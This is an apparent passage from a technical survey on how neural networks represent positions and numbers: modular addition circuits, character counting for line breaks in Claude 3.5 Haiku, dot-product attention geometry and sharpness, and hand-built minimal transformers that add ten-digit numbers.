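McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks follow one general plan. They find that a neuron in the first hidden layer receives one wave in $a$ plus one wave in $b$, whereas Nanda and colleagues had described neurons in terms of products. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and together the frequencies leave only one. The paper compares this to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 10 is the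 only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The networks' method doesn't require exact remainders, and the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and conclude that the Clock doesn't arise naturally in practice. They re-examined a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock. In the inputs to its neurons, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance for a given frequency, and the points filled a disc, as in a Pizza, rather than lying on a circle, as they would in a Clock. Hundreds of other trained networks gave similar results, except for those that receive the two vectors side by side instead of added together, which needed four dimensions.

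This changes Nanda and colleagues' account of the step before the MLP's output, where addition followed by a ReLU may do what they attributed to multiplication in attention. It is consistent with their measurements of the output, because a Pizza also produces waves in $a+b$. *The Clock and the Pizza* treated the two methods as distinct circuits, but the newer work suggests that its networks differ less than it seemed.

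Papers published in 2026 differ in how they describe modular addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still describes it as combining rotations, and reports that networks reduce modular multiplication to addition with a kind of logarithm. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that networks built from square waves also solve modular addition almost surely as their width goes to infinity, so the waves don't have to be smooth.

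### Counting characters in a line

The clearest trained example of a distance computation comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is much larger than the other models here. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how it breaks lines in fixed-width text. In one prompt, lines have at most 50 characters, and the last line so far, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine more with the space before it, so the model starts a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits, and the model stays on the same line.

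To decide whether the next word fits on the current line, the model must count the characters since the last line break, determine the line width, subtract the count from the width, and compare the result with the length of the word. The model has to compute the distance in characters because its input consists of tokens of varying length.

To see how the model stores the character count, the researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance in these averages, which form a twisting curve that resembles a helix in the first three dimensions. A linear estimate of the count still fits well, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though the averages lie on a curve. Separate classifiers used to identify the exact count were typically off by about five characters.

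The model builds this curve by adding the outputs of several attention heads. In the first layer, each important head attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. Because tokens average about four characters, the output of a head that switches after ten tokens can represent a count of about 40 characters before the switch and a larger count after it, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the heads switch at different points, so their sum bends. Five of these heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and adding heads from the second layer raises it to 0.97.

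The token for the previous line break stores the width of its line on a second curve. The model compares the two curves using attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. The query contains the current character count, and the key contains the line width. The head's weights rotate one curve relative to the other, much as a head that looks a fixed number of tokens back rotates position vectors, so the attention score is highest when the count is a certain amount below the width, whether the line is 60 or 120 characters wide.

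Gurnee and colleagues compared the directions of their classifiers for count and for width. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity peaked at about 0.25, when the count equaled the width, but inside a boundary head it reached almost 1, when the count was slightly below the width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no structure.

A single boundary head still only detects one offset. The model turns this into a measurement by combining several heads with different offsets. Suppose three heads respond most strongly with 4, 10 and 16 characters left, and that each one's attention to the line break falls by 0.1 for every character away from its peak. The middle head can't tell 7 characters from 13, but the three together can:

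| Characters left | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 13 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Each head scales its output by its attention weight, so the sum of the outputs depends on the remaining distance. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one head gives similar outputs for distances of 5 and 17 characters, but three heads together trace a curve on which the distances are evenly spaced. Two dimensions account for 92% of the curve's variance. Here the distance reaches the residual stream through the attention weights, without a tangent or an explicit product of sines.

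### Deciding whether the word fits

Near the end of the network, the model stores the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. As each number goes from 1 to 15, its representation traces a curve that bends only moderately. If both curves were straight, the model could subtract one number from the other along a single direction and break the line when the word is longer than the remaining space. The real curves are straight enough for this to work well. In real text, a flat boundary in three dimensions separated line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen line break scored higher than a randomly chosen other token 91% of the time.

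The remaining errors come partly from the three-dimensional simplification and partly from the model's uncertainty about the next word. Gurnee and colleagues don't explain how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines into one estimate, or how it handles words made of several tokens.

To test whether the model uses these curves, the researchers removed the subspace that holds the character count. This greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect on other tokens. They also replaced the average vector for 42 characters in the "aluminum" prompt with the average vector for other counts. Changing only the six main dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The same kinds of intervention worked for the two dimensions that hold the remaining distance.

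These tests show that the contents of the subspaces matter, but the evidence that boundary heads perform the comparison comes mainly from their weights and attention patterns. Another experiment supports the role of attention in counting. Some of the heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the prompt drew their attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one, although the prompt's line length was the same. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect, and those that drew more attention away tended to lower the probability of a line break more.

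### Why the curve ripples

The vectors for nearby counts are similar. For counts further apart on the curve, the similarity becomes negative, then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing and attribute it to packing many distinct values into a few dimensions.

Ideally, each count would have a vector similar to those of its close neighbours and perpendicular to all the rest. This is easy with 150 dimensions. On a ring, the ideal pattern of similarities is a narrow peak, which is a sum of waves of many frequencies. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps the strongest waves, which for a simple peak are the low-frequency ones. Without the high-frequency waves, the peak gets wider and ripples appear on both sides.

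For a very narrow peak, the strongest waves all have about the same weight. Five dimensions then hold a constant and two pairs of waves, and two counts separated by an angle $\theta$ on the ring have the similarity

$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta}{5}$$

| Angle between counts | 0° | 72° | 104° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

These are the same waves that appear whenever the inner products of position vectors depend only on offset. The packing argument adds a reason for the similarities to oscillate, and could also explain the oscillating dot products in the two-layer model described earlier. Gurnee and colleagues mention GPT-2's position vectors as one of the first known cases of ringing.

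They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side along a ring and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve, although the simulation's rules didn't specify ripples. In three dimensions, the result looks like the seam of a baseball.

To measure distance, a boundary head needs more than a rippled curve. It needs a single linear map that moves every count's point on the curve to the point for a slightly larger count. Most rippled curves, including those in the simulation, have no such map, but a curve made of sine and cosine pairs has one, the rotation that previous-token heads can use. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, sine and cosine waves explain at most 10 percentage points less variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible. The match isn't perfect, partly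 because the model represents large counts more coarsely than small ones.

The argument gives a reason to expect rippling when space is limited, but it doesn't establish that training found the best trade-off for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best trade-off depends on how many dimensions are available for counting and how much accurate counting improves the model's performance, and the toy calculation takes both as given.

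### The same task in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in open-weight models. The researchers wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters, checked whether each model predicted the line breaks, and fitted a linear estimate of the character count at every layer.

| Model | Correct line breaks | Best layer for the count | $R^2$ | Variance in three dimensions |
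|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 78% | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 63% | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Pythia, 410M | 64% | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Pythia, 160M | 36% | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

(B and M stand for billions and millions of parameters.)

Most of the models have a smooth curve for character count, so Claude 3.5 Haiku isn't unusual. GPT-2 is the exception, and even its largest version gets only 20% of line breaks right, far fewer than the much smaller Pythia model with 410 million parameters. T-Tech suspects that the training text explains the difference, since counting characters is of little use for predicting text that rarely contains wrapped lines. GPT-2 small has a clear helix for token positions, so a model can evidently have a curve for token position without having one for character count.

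The results differ from the original study in two ways. The count was easiest to read in the middle layers or slightly earlier in most models, and never in the first two layers. Three dimensions in these models usually held about as much of the variance as six did in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Some of this may come from the set-up, in which all the lines had the same maximum width. The number of characters left was almost exactly 150 minus the count, so a linear estimate can't show whether a layer stores the count or the remaining distance, which Claude 3.5 Haiku computes later. The original study varied the width, so it could separate the two.

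The curves in the stronger models also complete one turn in about 155 characters, close to the line length. This match, which T-Tech points out, is weak evidence that the models have adapted to that length, because PCA would produce a wave of about this length from almost any smooth curve measured over 150 characters.

A better linear estimate also doesn't always go with better line breaks. The two Pythia models have almost the same $R^2$, but the larger one predicts nearly twice as many breaks correctly. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model has an $R^2$ of only 0.49, although its family gets 64% to 75% of breaks right. A linear estimate may miss information that a curved representation keeps in other directions, or a later step, such as comparing the count with the width, may limit accuracy. T-Tech didn't examine the attention heads that would make this comparison or intervene on the curves,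 so the evidence for boundary heads still comes only from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

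## How few dimensions are enough to pick out a position?

An attention head can look back to earlier positions using two dimensions if the positions are arranged on a circle. GPT-2 small uses about a dozen of its 768 dimensions to represent position. The minimum depends on a geometric property of the dot product, and one task needs fewer than two dimensions. But with few dimensions, the scores for different positions are close together, so the head needs large weights and precise arithmetic to separate them.

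### Only corners can come first

A head ranks the visible keys by their dot products with a query $q$. Suppose one key, $k_t$, is a weighted average of the others, with weights $\lambda_j$ that are never negative and add up to 1. Its score is then the same average of their scores:

$$q^\top k_t = \sum_{j \neq t} \lambda_j\, q^\top k_j \;\le\; \max_{j \neq t}\, q^\top k_j$$

An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so no query puts $k_t$ alone in first place. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A key at a corner of the hull lies outside the hull of the other keys, so a flat boundary separates it from them, and a query perpendicular to that boundary and pointing towards the key ranks it first. A key can be alone in first place only if it is a corner of the hull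 of the visible keys. With the keys 1, 2 and 3 on a line, a positive query ranks 3 first, a negative query ranks 1 first, and no query puts 2 alone in first place.

Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, call keys inside the hull "unselectable". They trained a four-layer language model with eight coordinates per token and layer normalisation that didn't rescale the vectors. In each layer, between 32% and 51% of the keys were unselectable. With ordinary layer normalisation there were none, because it gives all vectors the same length and so places them on a sphere, where every distinct point is a corner of the hull. Brody and colleagues expect the problem to matter less in wide models, where a key rarely falls inside the hull of the others.

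Layer normalisation constrains very narrow models because subtracting the mean removes one of their few dimensions. With $d = 2$, every vector becomes either (1, −1) or (−1, 1) before the learned scale and offset are applied, so at most two positions remain distinguishable. With $d = 3$, the normalised vectors lie on a circle.

A head can also lose corners when it projects the stream onto fewer dimensions. For example, a circle projected onto a line has only two corners, at the ends of the resulting segment. Even if every key is a corner, the same matrix $M$ still has to turn each position's vector into a query that favours the right key.

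### One dimension and the causal mask

On a line, only the largest and smallest visible keys are corners. The mask lets the set of visible keys grow as the head moves through the text, so this limit does not by itself rule out looking back by a fixed offset. The two short proofs below are original.

A head can find the previous token with one-dimensional positions if they alternate in sign and keep growing. Let $p_i = (-1)^i\, i$, which gives 0, −1, 2, −3, 4 and so on, and let $M = -1$. The first three positions with a predecessor give these scores:

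| Attending position | Score of 0 | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0** | −1 | hidden | hidden |
| 2 | 0 | **2** | −4 | hidden |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | **6** | −9 |

The previous token has the highest score in each row. From position 3 on, it scores $i(i-1)$, the token three places back scores $i(i-3)$, and tokens at even offsets score zero or less. The previous token therefore keeps the highest score in text of any length, by a margin of $2i$.

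If each position is represented by a single number, a head cannot look two tokens back once there are five positions. At position 2, the head must rank $p_0$ first among the first three positions. At position 3, it must rank $p_1$ first among the first four, and at position 4, it must rank $p_2$ first among all five. All three sets contain $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$, so each of these numbers would have to be either larger or smaller than both of the others. This is impossible because one of any three numbers lies between the other two or equals one of them.

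The proof uses only the keys, so a different $M$ or query wouldn't help. It also works for every larger offset, given enough positions. It doesn't apply to attending to the previous token, because $p_2$ is still hidden when the head has to pick $p_0$.

### What a circle costs

On a circle, every position is a corner, whatever the length of the text, and a rotation matrix supplies the right query for any offset. Two dimensions are therefore enough to find a token any fixed number of places back. But the score gap between the target and its neighbours, $1 - \cos(2\pi/n)$ for $n$ positions, is only 0.076 for 16 positions and 0.000019 for 1,024. The table shows how large the sharpness β must be for the target to get 99% of the weight, if no position vector is longer than 1:

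| Position vectors | Dimensions | β for 16 positions | β for 1,024 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating signs (previous token only) | 1 | 69 | 4,700 |
| One circle | 2 | 70 | 280,000 |
| Two circles | 4 | 12 | 620 |
| Random directions | 64 | 8 | 13 |

The lengths in the first row grow with the square root of the position, $\sqrt{i/(n-1)}$, which keeps the gap at $1/(n-1)$ or more. For 1,024 positions, the line needs a β about 60 times smaller than the circle does, despite having one dimension fewer. Its task is easier because it uses the mask and handles only one offset, while the circle has to separate each position from neighbours on both sides.

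In the row with two circles and 1,024 positions, one circle turns once over the whole text and the other turns once every 32 positions. The two extra dimensions lower β by a factor of about 450.

The last row is an estimate. The dot product of two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions is roughly normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, or 1/8 for 64 dimensions. If the query equals the target's vector, the target scores 1. The expected total weight of the rivals, relative to the target, is then

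$$(n-1)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\beta^2}{2d} - \beta\right)$$

For 1,024 positions, this falls to about 1% at β ≈ 13.

A head with few dimensions for position needs a large β, which requires precise arithmetic as well as large query and key weights. In the common 16-bit floating-point format with an 11-bit significand, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so on a circle of 1,024 positions the target and its two neighbours would get the same score after rounding. Multiplying the scores by β before rounding doesn't help, because the spacing between representable numbers grows too, and a β of 280,000 is beyond the format's maximum of 65,504.

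Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, derive the required sharpness for any set of scores. They count the tokens, including the winner, whose scores are within $t$ of the highest. If this number is $N(t)$, the critical scale for β is

$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\log N(t)}{t}$$

As texts get longer, attention can't separate the leading tokens if β grows more slowly than Λ. If β grows faster than Λ, attention collapses onto one token, which is the desired behavior for a previous-token head.

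A few very close rivals require a far larger β than hundreds of more distant ones. On the circle of 1,024 positions, three tokens lie within 0.000019 of the top score, which gives a Λ of about 58,000. With random vectors in 64 dimensions, hundreds of rivals are within about 1 of the top score and hardly any are much closer, so Λ is only about 6. The β in the table is about five times Λ for the circle and about twice Λ for the random vectors.

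Hayase and Karakida also trained a model the size of GPT-2 small with a learnable β for each context length. The learned β grew roughly as the 0.4 or 0.5 power of the logarithm of the length, which is an increase of about a quarter between 64 and 1,024 tokens. Each β had to suit everything the model's attention does, so this growth is weak evidence about previous-token heads in particular.

### Letting the vectors grow

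A head doesn't need a large β if the position vectors can grow. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) lists both unbounded position vectors and a larger β among the ways to make softmax attention act as if it selected a single token. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built constructions, uses the coordinates $j$ and $j^2$ to look up positions. The points $(j, j^2)$ lie on the parabola described earlier, and each one is a corner. Giving each position its own perpendicular direction instead makes the scores easy to separate, but needs as many dimensions as there are positions.

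The parabola requires precise weights as well. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, studied this in a one-layer model that receives a string of zeros and ones and a number $k$, and has to return the $k$-th symbol. For weights that are slightly off, the score of a position $\Delta$ places from the target, minus the target's own score, is

$$\Delta\,(2\chi k^2 + \ell k + \phi) + \Delta^2(\chi k + \delta)$$

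Here $\chi$, $\ell$, $\phi$ and $\delta$ are combinations of the query and key weights. In an ideal solution, the first three are zero and $\delta$ is negative, so the score falls on both sides of the target. Suppose $\delta = -1$ and the only error is $\ell = 0.01$. At $k = 50$, the next position scores 0.5 less than the target, so the head still picks the correct symbol. At $k = 200$, the next position scores 1 more than the target, so the head picks the wrong symbol.

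A weight setting works for every position up to $n$ only if $\chi$ is within about $1/n^2$ of zero and $\ell$ within about $1/n$. Zhu and Chiang prove that the share of bounded weight settings that give an exact solution shrinks as $1/n^3$, so about one in a thousand of these solutions still works when the text is ten times as long.

They then trained the model with 20 random seeds on strings of up to 51 symbols. At ten times that length, it answered 60% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. In a modified model, the error that grows with $k^2$ no longer increases with length, so the share of exact solutions shrinks only as $1/n$. This model reached 85%.

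With $(\sin j, \cos j)$ as position vectors, the share of exact solutions is zero and accuracy was 50%. Crowding on the circle would explain this, because any $n$ points on a circle include two that are at most $2\pi/n$ apart, while the sharpness in this model can grow only with the logarithm of $n$. However, the share of exact solutions doesn't perfectly predict what training finds. On a different task, deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, the share shrank faster with sinusoidal vectors than with no position vectors, yet the model with sinusoidal vectors did slightly better on long strings.

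### One rule or a thousand stored links

The estimate for random vectors assumed that the query already equals the target's vector. If no rotation produces that query, the head has to store which vector comes before which.

*Birth of a Transformer* shows how a matrix can store these links. It freezes the position vectors at random values and builds the previous-token head from a sum with one term for each pair of neighbours:

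$$M = \sum_{t} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top$$

If the vectors were exactly perpendicular and of length 1, $p_i^\top M p_{i-1}$ would be 1 and all other scores would be 0. Random vectors overlap slightly, so every stored link adds noise to every score. The standard deviation of this noise is about $\sqrt{n/d^2 + 2/d}$.

The trained models in the paper used 256 positions and 128 dimensions. At that size, the noise is about 0.18, and a rival almost never reaches a score of 1. With 1,024 positions and 64 dimensions, the noise is about 0.53, and around 30 rivals would outscore a target with a score of 1 at the end of the text. A larger β would strengthen these errors. The β of 13 in the table isn't achievable with links stored as a plain sum, though training might find a better matrix.

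The advantage in that row comes from having 64 dimensions and doesn't require random vectors. We can instead build each position's vector from 32 circles, with frequencies drawn at random between 0 and π radians per position, and scale the combined vector to length 1. The score of a wrong position again averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/8, so the estimate again gives a β of about 13. But with the circles, a single rotation matrix turns each position's vector into the next one's for all 1,023 pairs of neighbours.

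Stored links also take longer to learn. In *Birth of a Transformer*, the matrix learned the links for the first 64 positions much faster than those for later positions. The training task rewards the head mainly for recognising the first appearance of certain words, which usually comes early in the text.

Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, restate the paper's result for a simplified training step. Leaving aside the chance that one of those words appears at position $t$, the strength of the link there is proportional to $1/t$. The link at position 200 is then one-twentieth as strong as the one at position 10, and the lower chance of one of those words appearing at position 200 weakens it further.

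Wang and Sato compare this with a model that has a vector for each offset. A single vector, $r_{-1}$, marks the previous token, so the head works equally well at all positions. In their model, however, the query contains only the current word, and training has to link $r_{-1}$ to each word separately. The head therefore fails at words that never occurred in training, while a head that links absolute positions still works on them. Their relative encoding stores one link per word instead of one per position, and a rotation needs neither kind of link.

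### A trained model with two dimensions

*Sparse attention 4* shows what training finds when a model has only two coordinates for everything. The model reads four tokens from a vocabulary of 30 and must output the third. It has one attention layer, without an MLP. As described earlier, the third place's vector ends up opposite the other three, roughly along the line $s = (1, 1)$. The learned query-key matrix is

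$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -0.41 & 1.35 \\ 0.19 & -2.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

and $s^\top M s$ is about −1.1. If the third place had the vector (−1, −1) and the others (1, 1), the positional score would be 1.1 for the third place and −1.1 for the others. The head would give the third place 76% of its weight. Vectors 1.6 times as long would raise this to 99%.

The model solves the task only approximately. Its errors increase with a larger vocabulary or longer context and decrease with more embedding dimensions. Liu, who wrote the post, sees this as inefficient and argues that a one-dimensional position vector should be enough if attention used a more suitable comparison than the dot product.

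For this task, one dimension is enough even with the dot product, because only the last token has to attend to an earlier one. If the third position is encoded as −1, the others as 1, and $M = -1$, the third position scores 1 and the others score −1. The trained model does much the same, since its position embeddings differ mainly along one line.

The 30 tokens probably need the extra dimensions more than the four positions do. The model also chooses its output by dot products, so the corner rule applies to its vocabulary. In one dimension, it could rank at most two tokens first, unless the output had a separate bias for each token. In two dimensions, the tokens spread around a circle in random order, about 12 degrees apart. With 100 tokens, the spacing is 3.6 degrees, and crowding made training less stable. A learning rate that worked well for 30 tokens made the 100 token vectors swap places,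 with large spikes in the loss. The experiment doesn't separate the dimensions that help with position from those that help with tokens.

### Changing the comparison

Liu's proposal does make a difference for a head that has to work from every position. If the score were $-(p_i - p_j - k)^2$ instead of a dot product, the position numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on would be enough to find the token $k$ places back, because expanding the square gives the $p_j^2$ term that the parabola's second coordinate supplies in a dot product.

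*How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a first-layer head that attends to the previous token without position vectors. The head's query and key weights are zero, so its attention scores depend only on an ALiBi penalty, which grows with distance at a slope of $p$. The mask hides the current token as well as later ones, so the previous token has the smallest penalty and gets a weight of at least $1 - e^{-p}$. A slope of 4.6 is enough to give it 99% of the attention at any sequence length.

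A single head of this kind can't give more weight to a distant token than to a nearer one, but several heads together can retrieve the distant token. Suppose one head divides its weight between the previous tokens in the proportions 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and so on, while a steeper head attends only to the nearest token. If the output matrices subtract 0.9 times the second head's output from the first's and multiply the result by 10, the nearest token drops out. The token two places back then has a weight of 0.9, and the one before it has 0.09. Wang and colleagues prove that the error of such combinations falls quickly as heads are added. The position takes up no dimensions in the residual stream, but the construction gives each retrieved token its own set of coordinates there.

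### Several positions at once

Some tasks require a model to give two targets equal probability. In *Bigram 1*, Liu trained a model on a random walk around a ring of ten points, where each step goes to the left or right neighbour with equal probability, so the best possible perplexity is 2. With two embedding dimensions, the model got stuck at a perplexity of about 3, while four dimensions were enough even for 1,000 points. When the walk could only go right, two dimensions were enough. Liu suggests that a walk with $k$ possible next points might need $2k$ dimensions.

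The corner rule extends to ties. Two points can tie for first for a query only if an edge of the hull connects them. For the walk, edges would have to connect 0 with 2, 2 with 4 and so on back to 0, and the odd numbers in the same way. Those edges form two separate rings of five points. In two dimensions the hull is a polygon, whose edges form a single ring, so two dimensions can't work.

Three dimensions are enough if the even points form a pentagon above the odd ones, because the sides of both rings are then edges of the hull. A matrix that flips the third coordinate sends each point's query to its two neighbours on the other level. With an odd number of points, two dimensions are enough, because steps of two visit every point before returning to the start. These constructions show that this walk doesn't strictly need four dimensions, but not that training would find them.

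$2k$ dimensions are needed for a stricter requirement, that a head be able to tie any $k$ positions for first place. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) gives the classical result that if a hull in $h$ dimensions has more than $h + 1$ corners and $k > h/2$, some group of $k$ corners can't tie for first place. Points on the curve $(t, t^2, \dots, t^h)$ reach this limit. For $h = 2$, the curve is a parabola, and any single position on it can come first.

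Such curves again pack positions tightly. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, study a task in which each token lists $q$ positions and the head must average the data stored at those positions. With unlimited numerical precision, their construction uses the same kind of hull, and a number of dimensions proportional to $q$ is enough. With limited precision, their construction needs about $q$ times the logarithm of the text's length in dimensions.

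## How do the smallest addition transformers line up digits?

To write one digit of a sum, a transformer has to fetch a digit from each number and determine whether the previous pair of digits produces a carry. If the numbers always have the same length, these digits are at fixed offsets, so an attention head can find them the way a previous-token head finds its target. The remaining arithmetic is simple, so addition is a good test of how few dimensions a complete working model needs.

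### The contest and its counting rules

AdderBoard (2026) is a public contest for the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers. Its organiser, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, had asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest model they could. Claude Code's model had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644, and other people then made much smaller ones. An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums exactly right and write each answer digit by digit. The code around the model may not contain anything specific to addition.

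One leaderboard is for models trained with a general-purpose algorithm, and a second is for models whose weights were set by hand. A hand-set model proves that a transformer of that size can add, but not that training would find the weights.

The counting rules let a model receive much of the information about which digits belong together without adding to its parameter count. Learned position vectors count as parameters, but sinusoidal vectors and other fixed encodings don't, and entrants don't count the period of a rotary encoding either. A number that the model uses in several places counts once. Entrants may also reverse the digits or insert separators, as long as the format is fixed and doesn't encode the answer.

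Different counting rules would give very different parameter counts. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, an account of a hand-coded entry, counts 95 parameters in its model if weights that merely copy a value are included and 36 if they are not. *TinyAdder*, a set of versions of this model, includes one with nine parameters, which its author concedes is pushing the rules. A similar contest, described in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, also counts frozen parameters and most other stored numbers.

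### One digit, traced through the weights

The easiest hand-coded adder to follow is a larger one, with 343 parameters, 176 of which are zero. N8python published all of its weights in *MLX 343 param qwen3 adder*, and the offsets and angles below are calculated from them. The model has two layers, two heads per layer and five coordinates per token. The head dimension is 2, so each head compares tokens on a single circle, and rotary encoding adds 1 radian of rotation per token.

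The prompt consists of 24 digits: a zero, the first number, two zeros, the second number and a final zero. Both numbers are reversed so that their units come first, and the model writes the sum in the same order. For each digit of the sum, the two digits the model has to add are 22 and 10 places before the latest digit in the sequence. The previous pair, which may have produced a carry, is 23 and 11 places before it.

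Suppose the model is adding 57 and 68 and has already written the 5 of 125. It now has to write the 2:

| Step | Computation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | Fetch and add the digits 23 and 11 places back | 7 + 8 = 15 |
| First MLP | Check whether 15 is greater than the last digit written, 5 | Carry of 1 |
| Second attention layer | Fetch and add the digits 22 and 10 places back | 5 + 6 = 11 |
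| Second MLP | Add the carry, then subtract 10 if the total is at least 10 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Output | Choose the closest digit | 2 |

The carry test works because the last digit written is the previous pair's sum, plus any carry into that pair, minus 10 if the pair produced a carry. If we subtract the written digit from the pair's sum, we get 9 or 10 if the pair produced a carry and 0 or −1 if it didn't. Two neurons are enough to tell these cases apart. The model can therefore handle a carry that runs through all ten digits without looking back further than the previous pair.

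The output step chooses a digit with the same parabola that a head can use to look up positions. If $y$ is the value the model has computed, each candidate digit $c$ gets a score of roughly $2yc - c^2$, which is highest for the digit closest to $y$.

The attention heads' scores peak slightly away from their target offsets. For the head that attends 23 places back, the peak is at 23.07. At 1 radian per token, 19 places are slightly more than three full turns and six places are slightly less than one, so offsets 4 and 17 have the next-highest scores. Moving the peak by 0.07 puts both at the same angular distance from it. With β at about 360, the target then gets 99.9% of the weight. The rotation also nearly repeats after 44 tokens, which can make a head with this frequency attend to the wrong token in longer texts, but this model's sequences never exceed 34 tokens.

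The model uses all four zeros in the prompt. When it writes the units digit, there is no previous pair, so the first-layer heads attend to the zeros before the two numbers. When it writes the eleventh digit, the second-layer heads attend to the zeros after them. Arch222 uses the same prompt for a one-layer model in *Handwritten Strict Transformer Adder (<100 params)* and warns that its weights don't support numbers with more than ten digits. Longer numbers would change the offsets in this layout.

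### Why a period of 19?

The smallest hand-coded entries have only two coordinates per token, one layer and one head. The board lists a rotary period of 19 for the top four, which had 10 to 27 parameters in April 2026, without a reason for this number. The explanation below is a reconstruction that fits the tricks listed for these entries, but the entries may work differently in detail.

A single attention head has to retrieve both digits with the same score. When positions lie on one circle, two distant tokens can both have the highest score only if they are a whole number of turns apart. With a period of 19, the corresponding digits of the two numbers should therefore be 19 places apart, which would put nine separators between the numbers.

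Other entries also seem to match the period to the format. Three hand-coded ones use sinusoidal position vectors with a period of 11, the distance between corresponding digits if a single plus sign separates the numbers. The smallest trained entry uses two rotary frequencies with a base of 3, so the slower one has a period of 10.9 tokens.

The choice of 19 may come from the standard rotary frequency. A head with two coordinates normally turns by 1 radian per token, so over 19 places it turns about 0.15 radians more than three full turns. Distances of 11 to 18 places all miss a whole number of turns by more than 0.4 radians. A designer starting from a standard model would therefore have had a reason to place the digits 19 apart, and could later have set the period to exactly 19.

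The same head can also provide the carry. Let its peak lie four tenths of a place beyond the current pair, towards the previous one. With a period of 19 and β at about 210, each digit of the previous pair then gets one tenth of the weight of a current digit, and all other tokens get practically none. If $s$ is the sum of the current pair and $s'$ the sum of the previous one, the head's output is

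$$\frac{10s + s'}{22}$$

For the second digit of 57 + 68, this is (110 + 15)/22. Multiplying by 2.2 gives 12.5, and subtracting a tenth of the last digit written (5) leaves 12, the sum of the current pair plus the carry. The result is 0.1 too low if the previous pair also received a carry, and exact otherwise. Two neurons can then subtract 10 when the result is above 9.5. The 20-parameter entry lists an MLP with two hinges, as this calculation requires.

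Liu's *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* (2026) uses similar weights without attention. Liu argues that softmax attention is poorly suited to reading a few tokens at fixed offsets, and replaces it with short convolutions, which take a weighted sum of nearby tokens, with one learned weight per offset. The ideal weights are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the trained model's weights came close to these proportions. The model wouldn't qualify for AdderBoard, which requires attention.

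Liu expected the ideal weights to give 99.5% accuracy, but by a simple count this holds only for individual digits. The method fails when a carry has to pass through two consecutive digit pairs that each sum to 9, which happens at about one digit in 200. This would make about 3.5% of whole sums wrong, so a model that relied only on these weights would miss the contest's threshold.

### Adding without lining up the digits

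*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes how the 36-parameter entry adds the numbers as wholes instead of lining up their digits. One head uses ALiBi with a slope of $\log 10$, so the weight it puts on an earlier marker falls tenfold with every place, which gives each digit its place value. The second layer averages over the whole text, counting the digits already written as negative, so the average represents how much of the sum is left to write.

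The model has to hold the entire sum in one coordinate. A 32-bit number stores only about seven decimal digits, so this design needs 64-bit arithmetic. The author doubts that training could find it, because the very large output scores would probably make training unstable and almost nobody trains in 64-bit precision. Like a head on a very crowded circle, the design uses fewer dimensions but needs more precision.

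### Positions in a trained adder

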